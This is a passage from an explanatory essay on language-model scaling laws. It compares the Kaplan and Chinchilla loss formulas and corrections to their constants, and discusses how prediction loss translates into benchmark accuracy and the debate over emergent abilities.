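The parameter curve implies that a model 346 times bigger would be only about 1.6 times as accurate on Ord's measure, even with as much data as it could use. PaLM's 2.1-fold gain in raw score looks less disappointing by comparison.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but his result also depends on the choice of unit. A loss of 6 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.25%, while a loss of 3 means about 5%. So the million-fold increase in compute that halved the loss also made the typical probability of the correct token 20 times higher. That gain is still small relative to the increase in compute, but it sounds much larger than a doubling.

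The loss also has a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. As a model approaches that floor, halving its total loss becomes impossible, even if it still has useful things to learn. Ord notes that a later curve from Hoffmann and colleagues bends away from a straight power law, and reads this as a sign that scaling is even worse than it appeared. But a loss approaching a floor would bend in the same way.

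Gwern makes the fullest case for the narrower sense in the comments on *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, a November 2024 Econlib post by the economist Scott Sumner. Sumner had argued that someone who reads a hundred good economics textbooks won't know even twice as much economics as someone who reads ten, and he connected this with a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's newest model had fallen short of the company's hopes. Gwern replied that researchers had measured these diminishing returns in detail and were using the resulting curves to design their models.

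Gwern wrote that the rumours were too vague to show whether the new model had done worse than the curves predicted. Training might have failed for technical reasons. The model might have used only ten times the compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last, in which case nobody should have expected a big leap. Or it might have predicted text as well as expected without getting better at useful tasks. The last possibility would be much worse news for anyone hoping for rapid progress.

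The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. Gwern is right about forecasts that already rest on a scaling curve. But even when a curve holds perfectly, the next step along it can be unaffordable. Ord's description of the scaling laws as "poor but predictable" fits that case, which a definition limited to shortfalls would exclude.

MIT IDE (2026), a brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy, finds that once training budgets are very large, spending more buys only a narrow advantage over models that cost far less to train. It attributes this partly to better hardware and algorithms, which help everyone. This could happen even if every model's performance fell exactly on its scaling curve.

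PaLM's slowdown above 62 billion parameters shows diminishing returns, at least in raw points. It was also a shortfall if a fitted accuracy curve would have predicted a larger gain. Gopher's worse-than-expected loss is closer to a real shortfall, but it came with a big jump on MMLU, so a shortfall in loss doesn't necessarily mean a disappointing test score.

### What a gain is worth

People care about loss and test scores mostly because they expect better models to be more useful, but, as Ord grants, usefulness may not rise in proportion to either. If a model's revenue rises fast enough with its quality, the financial returns to scaling could increase even while the returns in loss diminish.

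A small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that the longest task the model can finish with probability s is then about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, a model that is 90% accurate per step can manage about 7 steps. At 99% it can manage 69, and at 99.9% it can manage 693, so the last gain of less than one point makes the feasible task ten times longer. For a reliable model, the length at a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so error rates are a much better guide than raw scores to a model's value on long tasks.

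The effect is large only at high accuracy. At PaLM's 69.3%, the formula gives fewer than two steps, so the gain from GPT-2 to PaLM is still small by this measure.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a task that needed almost no knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received a word and added its number to a running total. Models with 8 billion parameters or more got the first turn right nearly every time, so a one-step test would have shown almost no benefit from further size. Over many turns, the bigger models kept the total correct for much longer, and the benefit didn't seem to be shrinking. But each model family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a curve. The models also did worse than the formula implies, because they made more mistakes once their input contained their earlier ones. Greater size did not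 fix this, but letting models reason in writing before they answered helped.

A longer task isn't automatically worth the cost, either. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, one reader pointed out that at a constant hourly wage, a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much. Doubling the length of feasible tasks would then justify at most a doubling of compute. The reader found the assumption of a constant wage implausible, and there are good reasons to doubt it. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of thresholds, where an expensive attempt solves an open research problem and a cheap one makes no progress. The same essay notes that a developer pays for training once but benefits every time somebody uses the model.

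Small advantages in intelligence could also have disproportionately large effects, as Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. By contrast, the AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in the newsletter Noahpinion, thinks intelligence has an upper bound. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) provides some direct evidence of what better models are worth to their users. In its experiment, translators worked with models of different sizes and earned more for better work. Their earnings per minute rose by 16.1% for every tenfold increase in the compute used to train their model. That return is small if one translator has to pay for the extra compute, but the total gain could be very large if millions of people use the same model.

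*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a follow-up with consultants, data analysts and managers, found weaker effects. Participants' earnings again tended to rise with the training compute of the model they used, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. When the models did the tasks by themselves, the quality of their work clearly improved with compute.

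## From parameter count to prediction loss

Developers planned the largest models of 2020 to 2022 around Kaplan and colleagues' formula for prediction loss. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a different formula, which implies that those models gained so little from their size largely because they were trained on too little text.

### Size with ample data

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters until their loss had almost stopped falling. The results fitted a simple curve:

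L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

N excludes the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers before the main layers process it. On this curve, doubling N cuts the loss by 5%, and increasing N tenfold cuts it by 16%.

PaLM has 346 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and 346^−0.076 is about 0.64, so the curve implies a 36% lower loss. The loss would fall from 2.30 to 1.47, and the typical probability of the correct token would rise from about 10% to 23%. This extrapolates the curve to a model 360 times as large as the largest model Kaplan and colleagues trained. They expected the curve to flatten at some point but saw no sign of that in their results.

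The curve also assumes that the training text never runs short. To find out what happens when it does, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on small portions of their dataset, and combined size and data in a single formula:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ ÷ D]^0.103

With unlimited data, this gives losses of 2.25, 1.89 and 1.58 for models with 1.5, 15 and 150 billion parameters. With D fixed at 23 billion tokens, the size of the full dataset, the same three models get 2.31, 2.09 and 2.01, and no model of any size gets below 1.99. The first tenfold increase in size then lowers the loss by 0.22, and the second by 0.08. The gains shrink in the same way if D grows while N stays fixed.

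Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model with N parameters needs about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens of text to stay close to the loss it would reach with unlimited data. For a model of Gopher's size, that is 1.5 trillion tokens, five times what DeepMind used. But they didn't advise developers to use that much, because they estimated that training a very large model and stopping long before its loss levelled off would reach a given loss with the least compute.

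### The three terms of the Hoffmann formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which they estimated at 1.69.

A/N^α is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained model with N parameters would have compared with an ideal predictor. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated A at 406.4 and α at 0.34, so doubling the number of parameters cuts this term by 21%.

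The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited text for a limited number of steps. With B at 410.7 and β at 0.28, doubling the number of tokens, D, cuts this term by 18%.

The two terms are added together, so increasing the parameter count reduces only the parameter term. A large data term stays large no matter how big the model gets.

The exponents here are much larger than Kaplan's 0.076, mainly because they apply only to the part of the loss above the floor, E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits curves to six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, and finds that adding a floor nearly doubles the exponent and reduces the error of the fit almost tenfold. So very small exponents, including those behind the claim of extreme diminishing returns, partly reflect a missing floor. But a floor doesn't make the total loss fall any faster. With unlimited data,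 Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.99 at GPT-2's size and 1.73 at PaLM's. The total falls by only 13%, though the part due to limited size falls by 86%.

The formula also led Hoffmann and colleagues to recommend that a developer with ten times more compute increase both parameters and tokens by a factor of about 3.2, whereas Kaplan and colleagues put most of the increase into parameters. Two other methods gave nearly the same answer. In one, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the other, they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, and higher for models that were too small or too big to train for long. At Chinchilla's scale, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

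One of the two main explanations for the disagreement is the training schedule. Training runs normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model as they near their planned end, which lowers the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run, so losses measured partway through were higher than they would have been in a run planned to stop there. They argue that this made short training look worse than it was and distorted the estimated balance between model size and data.

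*On the origin of neural scaling laws* favours the other explanation, that Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters. These make up a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a large one, so leaving them out exaggerates how fast the best model size grows. The paper's tests with very small models gave results close to Kaplan's when embeddings were left out and close to Hoffmann's when they were counted, with no change of schedule. Schedules may still matter more in deeper models.

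### Predicted losses from GPT-3 to PaLM

The table below applies Hoffmann's formula, with the published constants, to the four largest models in the comparison. Google reported training PaLM on 780 billion tokens. GPT-2 is missing for lack of a token count.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 | 43.9% |
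| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 67.5% |
| PaLM 540B | 1.4 | 0.042 | 0.192 | 1.924 | 69.3% |

Gopher's data term is almost five times its parameter term. An infinitely large Gopher trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, only 2.6% lower than the real Gopher's and no better than Chinchilla's. Training on ten times as much text would have lowered Gopher's loss by 0.119, compared with 0.028 for ten times as many parameters.

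Going from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters in the Gopher family lowers the predicted loss by 0.130, but another 39-fold increase on the same text would lower it by only 0.037. These diminishing returns may also explain why the 280-billion-parameter model predicted text less well than a straight line through the smaller models implied. If data becomes the main limit, larger models should fall short of the line in this way.

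The predicted losses of PaLM and Chinchilla differ by only 0.013 and their MMLU scores by 1.8 points, although PaLM has nearly eight times as many parameters and took about 4.3 times as much compute to train. With that compute, Google could have trained a model of 140 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, for which the same formula predicts a loss of 1.89 instead of PaLM's 1.92. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of 520 billion parameters, slightly smaller than PaLM, should be trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as PaLM was.

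PaLM at least had more text than its predecessors. Most of the large models that followed GPT-3 had around 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only 270 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.991, barely lower than GPT-3's 2.002. Its test results, as listed by Hoffmann and colleagues, were mostly just as close to GPT-3's:

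| Test | GPT-3 (175B) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530B) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| RACE-h | 46.8% | 47.9% |
| HellaSwag | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 60.5% | 78.2% |

Tripling the model's size raised scores by between 0.4 and 2.8 points on the benchmarks other than BoolQ. The developers enlarged the model without giving it more training data, which explains the small gains better than the collapse in returns to size that parameter counts alone would suggest.

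This matters for the argument from diminishing returns because PaLM and its predecessors were undertrained, so their scores understate how much a larger model can improve when its training data grows in proportion. But training a model 10 times bigger on 10 times as much data takes 100 times as much compute.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla. They had estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion, which left enough compute to train on 1.4 trillion tokens.

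Kaplan's older combined formula predicts the opposite result. With the same numbers, it gives a loss of 1.63 for Gopher, the larger model, and 1.69 for Chinchilla.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. It predicted text better on all 19 collections in the Pile, a standard set of test texts, and scored higher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. It averaged 65.1% on 62 BIG-bench tasks, against Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four of them. On RACE-h, a reading comprehension test, it scored 82.3% against Gopher's 71.6%. Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution about the text-prediction results, because Chinchilla's training data, four times as large as Gopher's, is more likely to include some of the test passages. They put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench.

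The experiment wasn't perfectly controlled. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also used a newer version of the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, stored the parameters more precisely during training, changed how it split text into tokens and slightly altered the mix of sources. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the old and new training set-ups on a model of 680 million parameters, and the new one was clearly better. So part of Chinchilla's lead came from these changes rather than from the balance between size and data, but two models at this scale are too few to determine exactly how much.

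A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. At a compute budget of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's method recommends a model of 4.68 billion parameters and Hoffmann's recommends 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of roughly each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Google's longer-trained version of PaLM 62B gained 7.7 points on MMLU without any new parameters. Together, these results make it very likely that undertraining held back the models of 2020 to 2022.

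### Corrections to the constants

The published constants contain errors. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the research institute Epoch AI recovered data on 245 of the original training runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. The published formula fitted the data badly. It also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20.

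Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, because they had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also made their margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

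The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658, and its best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. It changes the predicted losses as follows:

| Model | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Infinitely large Gopher | 1.941 | 1.949 |
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| PaLM 540B | 1.924 | 1.950 |

Gopher's data term drops from 0.251 to 0.132, while its parameter term stays at about 0.05. Data is still the bigger limit, but its term is now about 2.6 times the parameter term, down from about five times.

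With the corrected constants, a Gopher of about 2.2 trillion parameters would match Chinchilla, so the claim that no increase in size could have brought Gopher level with Chinchilla is wrong. Even without the new fit, undoing the rounding is enough to make an infinitely large Gopher better than Chinchilla. Increasing Gopher's size would still have been very inefficient, since a model that big would have needed eight times Gopher's training compute.

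The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ by as much as 15.2% from the counts implied by the models' described shapes. They repeated the fit with three different sets of counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time. The ratio would have changed with scale if all the counts had been wrong by the same fixed amount, as can happen when researchers leave out embeddings.

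*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the method that fixes compute and varies model size, probably the most widely used of the three. The biases are worst when the size and data exponents are far apart. The two exponents are close in Hoffmann's data, so the biases matter more for later studies that copied the method.

### Doubts about the formula's form

Even with the best constants, the formula may have the wrong shape. Because it adds a size term to a data term, an extra billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model reads a little text or a lot. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that it was false. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate gains added up to. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to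 a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. In their two main datasets, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula was usually much better at predicting the loss of models larger than those used to fit it. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports that Hoffmann's formula fits poorly when N or D is extreme, and that the version with k better predicts a larger model's loss.

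The new formula did about as well as the old one on the Chinchilla runs, where k was 0.77. But GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, with fewer than two tokens per parameter, are at the sort of extreme where the old formula tends to be inaccurate. In one dataset, Videau and colleagues found that the old formula's average error was 1.5% for runs with roughly two to seven tokens per parameter. On a loss of 2, that would be 0.03, more than twice the predicted gap between Chinchilla and PaLM, so the formula isn't accurate enough to determine which of those two models had the lower loss.

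Other researchers have proposed more flexible curves. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduces Farseer, a curve with nine constants, and reports better predictions for large models than Hoffmann's formula gives. Videau and colleagues couldn't reproduce this advantage consistently, perhaps because so many constants are hard to fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network fitted to the Chinchilla runs, which roughly halves the error on runs held back for testing. However, the network has no separate terms for size and data to interpret.

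The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits Hoffmann's formula to 117 models trained on computer code and gets a floor of 0.22 instead of 1.69, with a parameter exponent of 0.49 instead of 0.34. On the same runs, the Farseer curve fits slightly better and has a floor of zero. Curves with and without a limit to improvement can therefore fit the same data almost equally well, so E shouldn't be treated as a measured limit.

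The same ambiguity affects forecasts of large models. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted Hoffmann's formula in the standard way to each of four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves. Applying the formula to PaLM is a similar extrapolation, since PaLM's training compute was about 190 times that of the largest recovered run.

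More runs won't necessarily help. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that no fit can separate the size and data terms if every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, because the two terms then rise and fall together. Adding a third term for the interaction between size and data makes the problem worse.

Short extrapolations are much safer. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) kept the ratio fixed at 20 and used models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. A developer can rely on such a curve to predict the loss of a slightly larger model, provided the training recipe stays the same.

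### The gap between GPT-3 and Gopher

None of these corrections explains the biggest mismatch in the table of predicted losses. GPT-3 and Gopher differ by only 0.009 in predicted loss, but by 16 points on MMLU. From Gopher to Chinchilla, predicted loss fell by about six times that amount, but the MMLU score rose by only 7.5 points.

With the corrected constants, the predicted losses for GPT-3 and Gopher still differ by 0.009, and with Kaplan's formula they differ by 0.03. Both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and Gopher is only 1.6 times bigger, so any smooth formula based on N and D alone will predict similar losses for them.

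But N and D measure only the quantity of parameters and text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to models that DeepMind had trained on its own text collection, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different one. The formula therefore estimates the loss GPT-3 might have had if DeepMind had trained it. The content of the training text can change a test score a great deal, especially on a test of academic knowledge.

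The close match between Chinchilla and PaLM is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because Google's text and methods also differed from DeepMind's, and those differences could have moved PaLM's score several points either way. The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is much better evidence, because DeepMind trained both models on nearly the same mix of text.

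## From prediction loss to test accuracy

A steady fall in loss doesn't bring a steady rise in accuracy, even when models train on the same text. Hoffmann's formula predicts that loss in the Gopher family falls by 0.134 from 1.4 to 7.1 billion parameters and by 0.130 from 7.1 to 280 billion. MMLU scores rose by 2.2 points over the first step and by 30.5 over the second.

### Why accuracy follows an S-curve

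MMLU gives credit only for a model's top choice, so the probability of the right answer can rise gradually without changing the score on a question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as a threshold. A hidden score z rises smoothly with scale s, as z = a × log s + b, but the test records only whether z is above some level, so the recorded result jumps when z crosses that level.

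A benchmark averages thousands of questions with different thresholds. A weak model passes few of them, a better one passes many in quick succession, and only the hardest are left at the end. The average therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve, which is steeper if the questions are similar in difficulty. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual formula, which can be written as:

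accuracy = g + (c − g) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (L − M)))

L is the loss, g is the chance level and c is the ceiling. M is the midpoint, the loss at which accuracy is halfway between g and c, and k sets the slope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 25%, c is 95%, M is 2.00 and k is 12. The same fall in loss then has very different effects:

| Fall in loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
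|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35 to 2.25 | 26.0% | 28.3% | 2.3 |
| 2.05 to 1.95 | 49.8% | 70.2% | 20.4 |
| 1.75 to 1.65 | 91.7% | 94.0% | 2.3 |

The odds, corrected for chance and the 95% ceiling, rise 3.3-fold in every row. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that better prediction doesn't help on this test, or, from only the last row, that progress was over. The curve also explains how the Gopher models' gains could slow on LAMBADA while accelerating on MMLU, since the same models can be past the steep part of one test's curve and just reaching it on another's.

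### The two-step forecast for Llama 3

Before training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, Meta used an S-curve to forecast its score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It first trained small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations.

The researchers first forecast loss from compute. They took the best model at each compute budget and measured its loss on the correct answers to the test. They then fitted a straight line to these losses, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations planned for the largest model.

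The second step used an S-curve to convert that loss to accuracy. For this they added results from the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones and so covered a higher part of the curve. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the largest model used 3,800 times as much compute as any of the small ones.

This is a striking success for such a long extrapolation, but it is one model on one test. The Llama 2 results also meant that the second step required less extrapolation than the first.

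Loss on the correct answers is a better starting point than loss on general text. Loss on general text can miss what a particular test requires, as the gap between GPT-3 and Gopher on MMLU suggests. To address this problem, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, measure a model's loss on more than 200 separate collections of text. Their S-curve uses a weighted sum of these losses, with different weights for each test, because a test like MMLU requires both knowledge and reasoning. It predicted accuracy well on 14 benchmarks. Fitting so many weights requires many results, but a single training run can supply a lot of them because researchers can test the model at many points during it.

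### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

A forecast in two steps can go wrong in both. In the invented example above, an error of just 0.02 in the predicted loss becomes an error of about four points near the midpoint. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy from training compute, C:

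−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. This formula also produces an S-curve. For example, if −ln Q starts at 4 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, Q goes from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%, so the gains grow at first and then shrink.

The Apple researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8k. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had a slightly higher average error, 2.5 points. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, like Hoffmann's formula without the floor, had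 an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs.

In a comparison of the two methods, the direct method's simple formula was off by 1.5 points on average. Two-step forecasts were off by 4.4 points when the second step was a straight line and by 4.7 when it was an S-curve. This is good evidence for the direct method over short distances, but it doesn't show that the method would have beaten Meta's forecast, which reached hundreds of times further and used larger models to guide its second step.

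The direct method is also of little use for a test that small models can't do. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. MMLU wasn't among their 12 tests. The formula's constants also depend on the training text. When the researchers trained on ordinary web pages instead, general question answering still improved predictably, but scores on code and mathematics fell to chance.

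### Tasks that don't follow the curve

Accuracy on some tasks levels off early as models improve, and on others larger models do worse. Hu and colleagues argue that no simple formula can describe all of these patterns, so they trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy. For each new model, the network used the model's accuracy during the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual words to predict accuracy for the rest of the run.

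The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to each task. The S-curves did worse even though the researchers gave them the true loss at every later point, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The S-curves' errors were about four times as large on models with unfamiliar designs and training data as on models similar to those used for fitting.

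The MMLU results are particularly unflattering to forecasts based on loss:

| Method | Average error on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|
| Always predict the average past score | 3.9 |
| S-curve, given the true loss | 3.6 |
| Neural network, without any loss data | 2.1 |
| Neural network, with word probabilities | 2.0 |

The S-curve barely beat a method that ignores the model, and information about the loss hardly helped the network. Most of the models had a billion parameters or fewer, and MMLU scores at that size are usually near chance, so there was little improvement to predict from the loss. The network also needs the first part of the training run it is forecasting, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a much larger model is worth training.

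### Getting a signal from models at chance

A developer who wants to use small models to forecast performance on a hard test needs some sign of progress before the small models' scores start to rise. One way to get this is to make the test easier by degrees. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution along with each problem. In one version, the model saw the beginning of the solution. In another, it saw the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token.

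They tried this on Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, models trained with less than 10²² operations scored close to zero on GSM8k. With half the words of each solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7%. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so the researchers could fit one S-curve to both and then set the help to zero:

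accuracy = max(F, B + (T − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. B and T are the bottom and top of the S-curve. F is a hard floor, which lets accuracy stay completely flat before it starts to rise.

Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations and help from the stronger model, they forecast the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within three points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, including competition mathematics and very hard expert questions, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. However, guessing scores near zero on all these tests. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, the method would have to separate a small real gain from many lucky guesses,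 and nobody has shown that it can.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory and scores a model by the probability it gives the correct option, rather than by whether its answer is right. A rise from 15% to 24% then counts as progress even if the model still gives another option a higher probability. The paper models this probability as σ(d × (θ − z)), where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

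Across 6,612 saved versions of models and 37,682 questions, θ rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so the S-shape comes from the questions. Once the researchers had estimated the difficulty of every question, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to place a new model on the θ scale. But those estimates required results from existing models, so a test where no existing model can answer any question would still be a problem.

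### The dispute over sudden jumps

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how to interpret accuracy that stays flat over a wide range of model sizes and then jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper listed dozens of examples, including arithmetic and MMLU, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, developers might also get no warning before a dangerous ability appears.

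One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training method might be the reason. PaLM, which has the same general type of design, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters. So a score that stays flat as models grow is poor evidence that further scaling won't help.

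Gopher's 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 29.5% on MMLU, more than ten standard errors above chance. Wei and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the result when they reported that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing.

The best-known objection is that the jumps come from the scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) assumes that loss falls smoothly with size, so the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly too. If an answer has five tokens and earns credit only when all five are right, accuracy is about p⁵. As p goes from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so small models score very low even while their token predictions improve steadily.

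"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in accuracy come from the scoring rule. On GPT-3's arithmetic, counting wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer turned the jump into a smooth improvement. With the strict scoring but many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple choice, which give no partial credit.

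This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but only two parts of it apply to MMLU: the all-or-nothing choice between four letters, and the shortage of large models to test. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so errors can't build up over several tokens. The test also has over 14,000 scored questions, which is enough to detect slight improvements.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, checked whether the choice between letters was responsible. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals. On MMLU, all three stayed at about 25% until their loss fell to around 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes followed the same curve once they had the same loss. (The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens that these researchers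 used, so it can't be compared with the predicted losses of GPT-3 or Gopher.)

Du and colleagues still saw the take-off when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, which has no threshold, or with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The Brier score did improve before the take-off, but they point out that this needn't mean the model was getting better at the task. With four options, a model that gives 70% to one chosen at random and 10% to each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that gives every option 25% has a better (lower) score of 0.75, although it is no better at picking the correct answer.

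So the threshold in MMLU's scoring doesn't fully explain the flat stretch. A continuous measure can also hide progress if it compares the right answer with the wrong ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through each stage of scoring, using five model families. On ARC Challenge, the probability of the correct answer among all possible tokens was closely related to compute for about 90% of questions. Once they divided it by the total probability of the available options, the same was true of only about 40%. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score instead weakened it little, but didn't restore what the division had lost.

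Forecasting accuracy on a multiple-choice question requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, and ordinary scaling curves don't describe how the wrong options change. Suppose the probability a model assigns to the right option rises from 20% to 30% as the model grows, while the probability of a tempting wrong option rises from 15% to 35%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it now gets the question wrong.

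Other replies defend the idea that some jumps are real:

- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic that jump even under continuous measures. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to look for jumps on BIG-bench. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of 8.5, too low to count as a jump.
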